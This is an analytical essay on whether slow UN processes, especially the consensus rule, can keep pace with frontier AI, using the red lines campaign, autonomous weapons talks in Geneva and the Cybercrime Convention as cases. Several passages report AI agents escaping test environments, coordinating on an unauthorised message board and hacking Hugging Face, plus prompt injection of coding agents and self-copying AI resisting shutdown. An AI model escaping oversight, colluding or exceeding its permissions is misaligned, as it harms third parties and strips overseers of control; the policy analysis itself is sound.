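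Individuals took up AI much faster than that. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The economic effects are uneven. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages in Denmark.

Even the companies that build AI do not turn all of its new abilities into faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said overall progress would probably lag behind OpenAI's measures of agent activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

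The right measure therefore depends on the subject of the talks. A group discussing employment should follow diffusion, since a model that few firms use displaces few workers. Capability matters more for a group discussing cyber attacks, because a single capable attacker can do a lot of damage before the technology spreads through the economy.

### Changes that matter to a negotiator

Diplomats have little reason to reopen a text just because the task horizon has doubled. New hazards, new actors and lower costs are better reasons, but these changes happen less often than every four months.

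By a rough count, frontier AI produced about one new source of hazards a year from 2023 to 2026. Chatbots gained a mass audience in early 2023, making fluent text for fraud and propaganda cheap to produce. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI links them to the acceleration in coding and mathematics. Coding agents then came into wide use and gave attackers a new target. According to the Panel, attackers could trick these agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. By mid-2026, leading developers were restricting access to some models because the models exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds. The count depends on how these changes are grouped, but a four-year round of talks would still have had to deal with several of them.

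Few countries have joined those that build frontier models. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. But many more people can run a capable model, because some companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot withdraw such a model or stop a user from removing its safeguards. METR added open-weight models to its measurements in March, June, August and November 2025. Each open-weight release can give a capability to people who could never have built the model themselves, so the number of potential actors can grow several times a year.

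Cost is harder to follow. Udinmwen reports that top AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on the newest agents. For security talks, it would be more useful to track the price of a fixed task, such as finding a flaw in a particular program, from year to year. METR's horizon does not include prices, so it can show that AI has become capable of an attack but not who could afford it.

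## What is lost if agreement comes late?

A late agreement may do less good than an early one and still be worth having. If states adopt in 2031 a rule they needed in 2027, the world goes without it for four years and then gets the benefit. The delay is fatal only if the later agreement can no longer achieve what the earlier one would have, either because the damage is permanent or because states will never again be willing to agree. Only some of the reasons people give for calling the UN's pace fatal meet that standard.

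### A deadline for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's yearly session, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). They use *red line* to mean a ban on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign backs no particular list, but its examples include bans on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

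The organisers' plan was more modest than their demand. They hoped states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that the Global Dialogue would define them more precisely in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing governments would open the way to treaty negotiations. Even if every step had succeeded, 2026 would have ended with treaty talks about to start and no enforceable limits.

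By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. They had come closest in two declarations. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland, Norway, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and other countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to test models before release, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, which they did not specify.

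Seven weeks later, six countries and ten AI companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The call contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The campaigners have since adjusted their demand. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society helped to write, urges governments to open negotiations on thresholds now. On 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If they meet that date, the framework will come about eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it would not have to include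 any bans.

States already accept some limits on AI. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. What the world lost by missing the campaign's deadline depends on what happens before states agree on the remaining limits.

### Why delay might be fatal

Negotiators may finish a text about systems that no longer exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that AI is developing faster than expert assessments and regulatory cycles, and calls for continual revision of its own report. Later events support the warning. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the episode in a separate brief that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From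 the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Diplomats who began work on an AI text in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind and would have had no reason to plan for hundreds of them coordinating a hack.

Agreement delay means that a text is already out of date when states adopt it, and revision delay leaves it that way for longer. Neither is fatal in itself, because states can replace an obsolete text. But harm can occur before they do, and governments may believe they have dealt with a problem when they have only dealt with an earlier version of it.

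A second group of critics cares more about who makes the decisions in the meantime. AI Safety Connect complains that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has objected that a very small group of men control AI with hardly any limits on their power. In September 2026, President Donald Trump convened top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Most other governments have little influence over such arrangements. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and that most states depend on systems they cannot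 build, inspect or audit. These critics expect the firms' own tests and thresholds to be the ones in use by the time the UN agrees on anything.

Agenda delay and agreement delay both give firms that time. But governments have imposed strict rules on established industries before. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made this point to the Security Council, citing aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Company rules can also be a useful starting point. The red lines campaign wants to build common limits from them, and cites OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

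Concentrated power is harder to undo than a bad testing standard. A company or government that gains a large lead while others negotiate can refuse their terms. The Panel warns that the concentration of AI could enable "authoritarian capture". If that happened, a later agreement would need the consent of the people it was meant to restrain.

Delay is most clearly fatal when it allows permanent harm. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, signed the red lines call to prevent "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, fears that with AI people may not get the chance to learn from their mistakes. They could have in mind an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that copies itself across the internet and resists every attempt to shut it down. The Panel says there are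 no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions.

Revising an agreement can't undo a disaster that causes permanent harm. The whole time between the first sign of danger and actual compliance matters, so a delay in implementation counts as much as any earlier delay. A treaty signed in time won't prevent the harm if governments then ignore it. For the same reason, a quick voluntary norm might be no safer than a slow binding one. The evidence for permanent harm is still indirect. The hacking of Hugging Face shows that agents can escape a test and act together against outsiders, but people stopped it and could repair the damage.

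The last reason is political. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that waiting "could mean less room, both technically and politically" for governments to intervene. A state might accept limits while nobody knows who will lead in AI, because the limits would also bind its rivals. Once it has a valuable lead, it would give up more by accepting them. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called for more oversight, but said that a race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part.

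Interest in an agreement has nevertheless grown along with the stakes. In the General Assembly's general debate, five delegations mentioned AI in 2022, and it came up in 128 of 194 statements in 2026. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But discussing AI more often does not mean that states are more willing to reach an agreement. At the Security Council meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

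The political prospects for agreement therefore seem to be improving among most states but poor with the United States, which matters most. A new American government or a frightening accident could change that, as crises have for some earlier treaties. A missed chance does permanent harm only if something irreversible happens before the next one, such as a disaster or one country gaining a lead that nobody can challenge. So the political argument shows that delay is risky, but it needs one of the other arguments to show that delay is fatal.

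### The danger of acting too early

Waiting to agree does harm, but governments also have a reason to hesitate, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car from the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. If states had negotiated a treaty on cars then, they might have regulated dust well but left out exhaust fumes.

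In the Panel's evidence dilemma, too, governments that wait to learn more may act too late. In Collingridge's account, however, waiting does bring knowledge. Everyone eventually learned what cars do, but by then cities and jobs had come to depend on them. With AI, waiting may not bring the knowledge governments need, because a careful study of this year's models comes out when companies have moved on to the next ones. In the evidence dilemma, governments may also be too late because the harm has already happened, even if the technology would still be easy to change.

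The two dilemmas also have different remedies. Collingridge recommended technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken. The remedy for the evidence dilemma is quicker evidence, for example from independent tests and incident reports, but the Panel describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". If every company stopped building new frontier models tomorrow, researchers could catch up and the evidence dilemma would ease, but businesses that had reorganised themselves around the existing models would still find it expensive to give them up.

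The red lines campaign shows on a small scale how an early rule could miss its target. Some of its suggested bans cover the "release" or "deployment" of dangerous systems, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. A treaty that copied the wording of those bans in 2025 would have had a gap by the following summer. In their September 2026 statement, the organisers asked for safety requirements that also cover companies' internal use of AI. They could revise their position quickly, but governments would probably need much longer to amend a treaty.

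States would have needed a new round of talks. Slow revision is therefore a problem whether agreement comes early or late, because mistakes in an early text persist and a late text goes out of date. If the UN could correct its texts every year, states would have much less reason to wait for certainty, since a mistaken rule would do little harm before it was fixed. Some bans are also safer to adopt early than others. For example, it is hard to imagine governments learning anything about AI in the next five years that would make them regret keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

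### Adoption is slower than invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that there is more time than the speed of AI research suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, because managers want proof that a system works and regulators insist on it.

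On this view, governments should concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, including ones nobody has predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. A UN text that took four years to negotiate would still come before most of the social change.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without their employers' permission, and that a sufficiently capable AI would not have to wait for slow institutions to adopt it. Members of both camps later agreed in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal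 technology if it came soon, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They still disagreed about whether such AI would come soon.

Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with job losses, and they can repair some of the damage later with retraining or benefits. It helps much less against attacks that need only one capable user, and in the July incident the agents did not need a customer at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason not to panic about late agreement on employment or education, but a weak reason not to panic about late agreement on security.

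### What states gain from slow talks

Another argument for a slow process is that governments can do useful work while they talk. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes six products for the Dialogue, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, and says they need a process lasting several years and covering at least the first two annual meetings. It warns against reducing the first meeting to two days of scripted national statements.

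Many governments need that time to learn. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If states wrote rules in six months, the few governments with their own experts would write most of them, and the rest would have to take the technical claims on trust. At the Barbados summit where Guterres set his new deadline, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted all states to have the chance to develop, try out and use AI in their own way. Participants proposed giving poorer countries that chance through regional pools of the specialised chips AI requires. Governments that take part on better terms may also be more willing to carry out what they agree, which would shorten delays in implementation.

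The cyber talks lend this argument some support. They gave diplomats a common vocabulary and led dozens of governments to work out and publish their views on international law. But these benefits came from the talks themselves, which could have continued after an early agreement. Delay on cyber norms was also less dangerous, because the victims of most cyber attacks can restore their files and change their passwords, so the world could live with waiting nearly seventeen years for norms. Whether it can live with a similar delay on AI depends on how soon AI can do permanent damage.

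### Two forecasts that disagree

Experts disagree by a decade or more about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, he expects AI to speed up its own development so much that it will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, "plausibly as early as next year".

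Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast on Patel's podcast. Erdil put the chance of an *intelligence explosion*, a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20 per cent before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. According to Patel's summary of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), both guests thought society needed a plan in either case.

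Suppose a UN group starts four years of talks in January 2027. If Patel is right, AI will have overtaken human experts before the group adopts its text. Under Erdil's median forecast, the group will finish about nine years before full automation. The two forecasts are for different milestones, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement a little. Even under Erdil's forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that the explosion comes in the first two years of talks.

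Patel's reasons mostly concern research that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. One reader objected that anyone who used AI all day in a real job would see nothing like this progress. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The forecast depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, removing that limit soon.

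Very capable AI might be safe, so neither forecast implies disaster. To see how much the forecasts matter, suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is *p*, and an agreement would halve it. If the agreement comes *L* years late, the delay raises the chance of disaster during those years by (1 − *p*/2)^L − (1 − *p*)^L. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, a four-year delay adds about 2 percentage points. With 10 per cent, it adds about 16. Two points is a lot for a global catastrophe. A government might accept that increase in return for a better text, but it would need an extraordinary reason to accept 16.

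The assumption that an agreement would halve the risk matters just as much. If governments and companies would ignore the agreement, nothing is lost by delaying it in either case. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks UN norms would be ignored can therefore be alarmed about AI without worrying much about the UN's pace.

### Slowing AI down instead

The gap between AI and diplomacy would also narrow if AI developed more slowly, even if negotiators worked no faster. If AI's doubling time rose from four months to eight, a four-year round of talks would span six doublings instead of twelve.

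Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, would go further and pause the search for better frontier algorithms until security and *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are good enough to continue. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The red lines organisers want a narrower measure, in which governments limit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to carry out the research that produces better AI, until it is safe. Their reason is that it would widen the gap between AI and the institutions that have to respond to it. Türk has asked companies to limit it as well.

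The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Meta want to continue at full speed. A slowdown would also delay benefits, such as the Panel's examples of earlier breast cancer detection and faster drug design. Patel used a different objection as the subtitle of the episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that starts too soon could end before governments had worked out how to use it.

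A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and researchers to competitors, and the frontier would keep moving without it. States face the same problem, so each would want proof that the others had slowed down too. That proof would be hard to get for Christiano's pause, since a small team can work on algorithms without building anything an inspector could see. Someone would have to define what must stop, check that it has stopped and decide when it may restart. Negotiators would therefore face agreement delay again, with more money at stake than in any cyber norm.

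They would need fewer signatures than a UN treaty, because the Panel estimates that the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the computing power. But they would still need the American signature, and Trump said of AI at the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

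## Is the consensus rule the cause of the delay?

People who find the UN slow often blame the consensus rule, because it lets one government hold up all the others. Defenders of the rule reply that a government that loses a vote can ignore the result. Events in November 2026 gave each side an example. In Geneva, Russia and the United States kept nearly a hundred other states from opening treaty talks on autonomous weapons. Four days later in New York, a UN committee approved a text on AI by majority vote, over the objections of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

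### How one objection weakens a text

In consensus drafting, the chair of the group usually listens to the delegations and then writes a draft. The delegations go through it section by section in a first reading and propose additions, deletions and alternatives. Disputed words go into square brackets. The chair then talks to the main opponents in private, issues a revised draft and starts again. When the brackets are gone or time has run out, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, brings down a gavel to adopt the text.

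The group that discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) followed this routine in its last session. In a transcript from the United Nations (2026), the chair tells delegates that they received the draft report that morning and proposes to give an overview before the first reading. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how little such a group may have settled after two years. Its first paragraph defines these weapons, and the definition begins with a clause in brackets. The draft also records the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

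That understanding encourages bargaining, because a state can give way on one paragraph in return for another and take back its concession if the other disappears. But it also means an objection on the last night can reopen everything.

Delegates can remove the brackets around disputed words by persuading the objector, deleting the words or finding vaguer ones. Persuasion is the hardest, because an objector who is content with the present situation loses nothing if the talks fail. The states that want a text have more to lose, so they tend to give up a strong word to save the rest. If they do this for each objection, the text gets weaker with every draft, even though most delegates preferred the first one.

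How much an objection counts also depends on which country makes it. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreement. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared it adopted anyway, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. A chair would probably not do that to the United States or Russia at a conference on weapons.

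### The law of the least ambitious program

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the general pattern in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", if a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties and they judge it only on its own merits, collective action will be limited to what the least enthusiastic party will accept.

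Suppose ten countries fish the same sea and must agree by consensus on how much to cut their catch. Nine would accept a cut of 30 per cent, but the tenth would accept no more than 5 per cent. They agree on 5 per cent, because the tenth country blocks anything higher. Even if the nine became worried enough to accept 50 per cent, the result would still be 5 per cent unless the tenth country changed its position.

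Each of Underdal's conditions suggests a way out. The nine could pay the tenth country to accept the cut, or make a concession to it in another negotiation, so that it no longer judges the cut only on its merits. Or, if the tenth country's catch is small enough for the nine's own cuts to rebuild the stock, it is not a significant party and they could go ahead without it.

The word "significant" makes the law mostly about countries whose cooperation the others need. A consensus rule gives every member a veto, including countries with no fishing boats. Majority voting formally removes those vetoes, but if the tenth country catches most of the fish, it can still ruin the agreement by staying out. Voting therefore removes the delay caused by insignificant objectors but does much less about the delay caused by significant ones.

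### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from 1980 with 128 parties. The CCW works through protocols, each of which restricts a kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. States have adopted five protocols, the latest in 2003.

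The talks began with a 2013 mandate for informal meetings of experts, held each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts that was open to every party, unlike the groups that discussed cyber security.

The parties renewed the group's mandate several times, arguing over a few words each time. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations campaigning for a treaty, had wanted a mandate to negotiate one, and called this result ambiguous. The group got ten days of meetings for 2022.

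In 2023 the mandate became to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). *Instrument* is deliberately neutral, since it can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls the mandate a "carefully crafted formula". It allowed states to work on the same draft for three years, whether or not they wanted a treaty.

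Support for going further grew quickly near the end of that period. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that a little over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft when a session opened in March 2026, and more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them. On the last day of the September session, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats doubted whether the states would agree. The group did adopt its final report by consensus that month, as its chair later told a preparatory meeting for the review conference (United Nations, 2026), but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down".

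At their review conference from 16 to 20 November, the parties then had to decide what to do next. In October, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) sets out both timetables and gives the most detailed account of the talks. Løvold's judgements are partisan, since he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

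By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the states ready to negotiate on the group's draft. During the conference it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Most governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Russia held that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

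### The last night in Geneva

Russia's first objection was procedural. Observers such as the European Union had long been allowed to speak at CCW meetings, and the day before the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to this. According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), Russia did object and blocked the agenda on the first morning, which mattered because the conference lasted only five days.

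The table shows what happened to the mandate during the week, as Løvold (2026) reconstructed it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | Wording under discussion | What the treaty's supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Agreement on the task and the result |
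| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules as the main aim |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding elements |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions" |

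The supporters made all these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that is true, the concessions on legal form could not have been enough, and the supporters gained nothing by making them.

The group of experts now has until the end of 2028 to write its instrument. The parties will then decide, also by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol, so a state that dislikes the finished text can block it a second time.

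Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, as calling it "a significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Diplomats are very slow", and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, as complaining that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

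The wording of the group's mandates gives the optimists a little support. Its task went from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. States are approaching a treaty, but each of these steps took two or three years, and weapons makers are unlikely to wait for them to finish.

### The same question, put to a vote

Three weeks before the conference, states had voted on almost the same question. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

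This is close to an experiment. The subject and most of the governments were the same, but the text passed easily under majority voting and failed under consensus. The comparison isn't perfect, because the vote in New York committed the 163 states to very little. The resolution called for another body to negotiate an "instrument", a word that let governments that wanted only guidelines support it. That may be why 163 states voted for it when campaigners could count only 98 open to a binding text.

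Even so, a majority vote in Geneva would almost certainly have produced a mandate to negotiate. It would not have forced Russia or the United States to accept anything, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The consensus rule also lets an objector block negotiations before they begin, which stops other states from negotiating rules for themselves.

### The Cybercrime Convention

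The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows what can happen when negotiators can vote. Russia proposed the talks, and the General Assembly approved them in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against. They feared that authoritarian governments would use a new treaty to justify censorship and surveillance, and they preferred the existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001.

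In 2021 the Assembly required the negotiating committee to try for consensus, but allowed a two-thirds majority to settle a question of substance if the chair decided that every effort had failed. This gave the opponents a good reason to take part, because the others could write the treaty without them if they stayed away, and by attending they needed only a third of the votes to keep out a clause.

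The committee held its first session in February 2022 and finished in August 2024. In the last session, Iran asked for votes to delete several safeguards, including a paragraph against using the treaty to suppress human rights. It lost the vote on that paragraph by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have blocked the treaty until the paragraph was removed. After losing the vote, Iran let the committee adopt the whole text without a vote. The General Assembly also adopted it without a vote that December.

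In October 2025, 65 states signed the convention in Hanoi, including Russia, China and many of the European countries that had opposed the talks. The United States did not sign. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, so a long delay could still follow the signing.

These negotiations were quicker than the talks on autonomous weapons, and they produced a binding treaty. They were still slow by the standards of AI, since the Assembly adopted the treaty five years after the mandate and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. More than two of those years passed before the first session, partly because of the pandemic, and the option of voting did not shorten that wait.

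The subject was also easier to agree on. Almost every government wants help catching criminals abroad, and a state that joins the convention gets that help in return for giving it, whereas a state that accepts limits on autonomous weapons gives up something its enemies may keep. The convention therefore shows that a voting rule can stop a few objectors from gutting a text that most states want, but it doesn't show that the same rule would have produced a weapons treaty that included the great powers.

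A text is also not better just because states finished it. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the convention to the end, mainly because it requires states to share electronic evidence for a wide range of serious crimes, including some that have little to do with computers.

### A divided vote on AI

The Second Committee's vote on AI in November 2026 looks very similar to the one that began the cybercrime talks. Russia again proposed the text, 79 states again supported it, and the United States and the European Union again opposed it. In the AI vote, 57 states voted against and 47 abstained. EconoTimes gives several governments' reasons in its summary of the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade".

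Much of the opposition was about procedure. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, for the EU, complained that the draft would influence another UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance there. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said the need for a vote proved that there was no consensus. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything.

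The supporters talked more about who controls AI. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in making the technology and its rules. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that AI should not be a monopoly of a few states or companies, according to Вести (2026), a Russian state news site. Some states had narrower concerns. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the committee to respect the existing mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the Dialogue's second meeting.

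The draft passed with 58 per cent of the 136 yes or no votes, because it needed only a simple majority and abstentions do not count. It would have failed under the two-thirds rule of the cybercrime talks. The resolution on autonomous weapons, with 97 per cent, would have passed under either rule. A two-thirds requirement would thus let through a text that only a handful of states oppose but block one that divides the membership.

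The narrow vote did not have to make the AI text useless, since the 2019 cybercrime resolution had even more votes against it and still opened negotiations on a treaty. Its opponents had to join those negotiations or lose control of the result. The 2026 AI draft affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI and supports two bodies that already exist, so opponents can ignore it without missing anything.

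Such votes were not unusual that week. On 24 November the same committee had voted on nine of 12 drafts, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), and the next day it voted on 12 of 13. A text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to 3 after the United States objected to its mention of meetings in Tehran. The objection delayed the other governments by a few minutes, but it could have blocked the resolution in a body that required consensus.

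### The case for consensus

The best argument for consensus is that rules don't bind the states that reject them, and the capable states are the ones that matter. The standard example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, where majority voting avoided the delay but didn't resolve the disagreement. Negotiators adopted the treaty in 2017, less than four months after their first session, by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

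Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds. Suppose a consensus text has strength *w* and applies to every state, while a majority text has the greater strength *m* but applies only to the states that want it. If the unwilling states account for a share *s* of the dangerous activity, the majority text achieves *m*(1 − *s*). The majority text does more good than the consensus text if *s* is less than 1 − *w*/*m*.

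If the majority text is eight times as strong as the consensus text, voting is better unless the unwilling states account for more than 87.5 per cent of the activity. For most weapons, no two countries come near that share. For frontier AI, the United States and China together exceed it, if computing power is a fair measure and the Scientific Panel's estimates (75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China) are right. If both stayed out, the majority text would achieve slightly less than the consensus text (0.8 against 1). If only the United States stayed out, the majority text would achieve twice as much as the consensus text.

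The calculation assumes that states obey the weak text, which favors consensus. Attacks on infrastructure continued after all states had agreed to the cyber norms. The calculation also leaves out what countries outside the treaty might do, which favors voting. Such a country may attract the companies and researchers that the treaty restricts, so the activity moves instead of stopping.

Consensus has other merits. A complaint carries more weight if the accused government accepted the standard, as with the cyber norms. A state that knows it can block a result also has less to fear from joining the talks. Russia might have left the CCW if the majority had been able to outvote it.

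But the argument from capable states justifies a veto only for those states. Syria, Iran and North Korea were not leading arms exporters when they blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, and Cuba was not a leading cyber power when its expert publicly opposed the draft language on armed conflict in 2017. Giving a veto only to the few states whose cooperation the others need would fit the argument better. However, this rule would closely resemble the Security Council's, and most governments would probably reject it for that reason.

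### Separating procedure from disagreement

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which states keep the text but change the rule for adopting it. When supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took it from the blocked conference to the General Assembly, the veto had delayed it by only five days. The delay was short because the General Assembly could adopt the treaty by vote and most states had already agreed on what they wanted.

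For autonomous weapons, the rule has caused more delay, but much less than the whole thirteen years. If the parties had been able to vote in November 2026, they would probably have opened negotiations, so it is fair to blame the rule for the two years of "elaborating" that follow. It may also be partly to blame for the five years since 2021, when many governments already wanted a treaty. The case for blaming it before then is weak. Even in August 2026, only 66 of the 128 parties, a bare majority, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the group's draft, and five months earlier there had been far fewer. Some parties may have kept quiet because they knew that a majority would make no difference. If so, the rule was hiding support for negotiations as well as blocking them.

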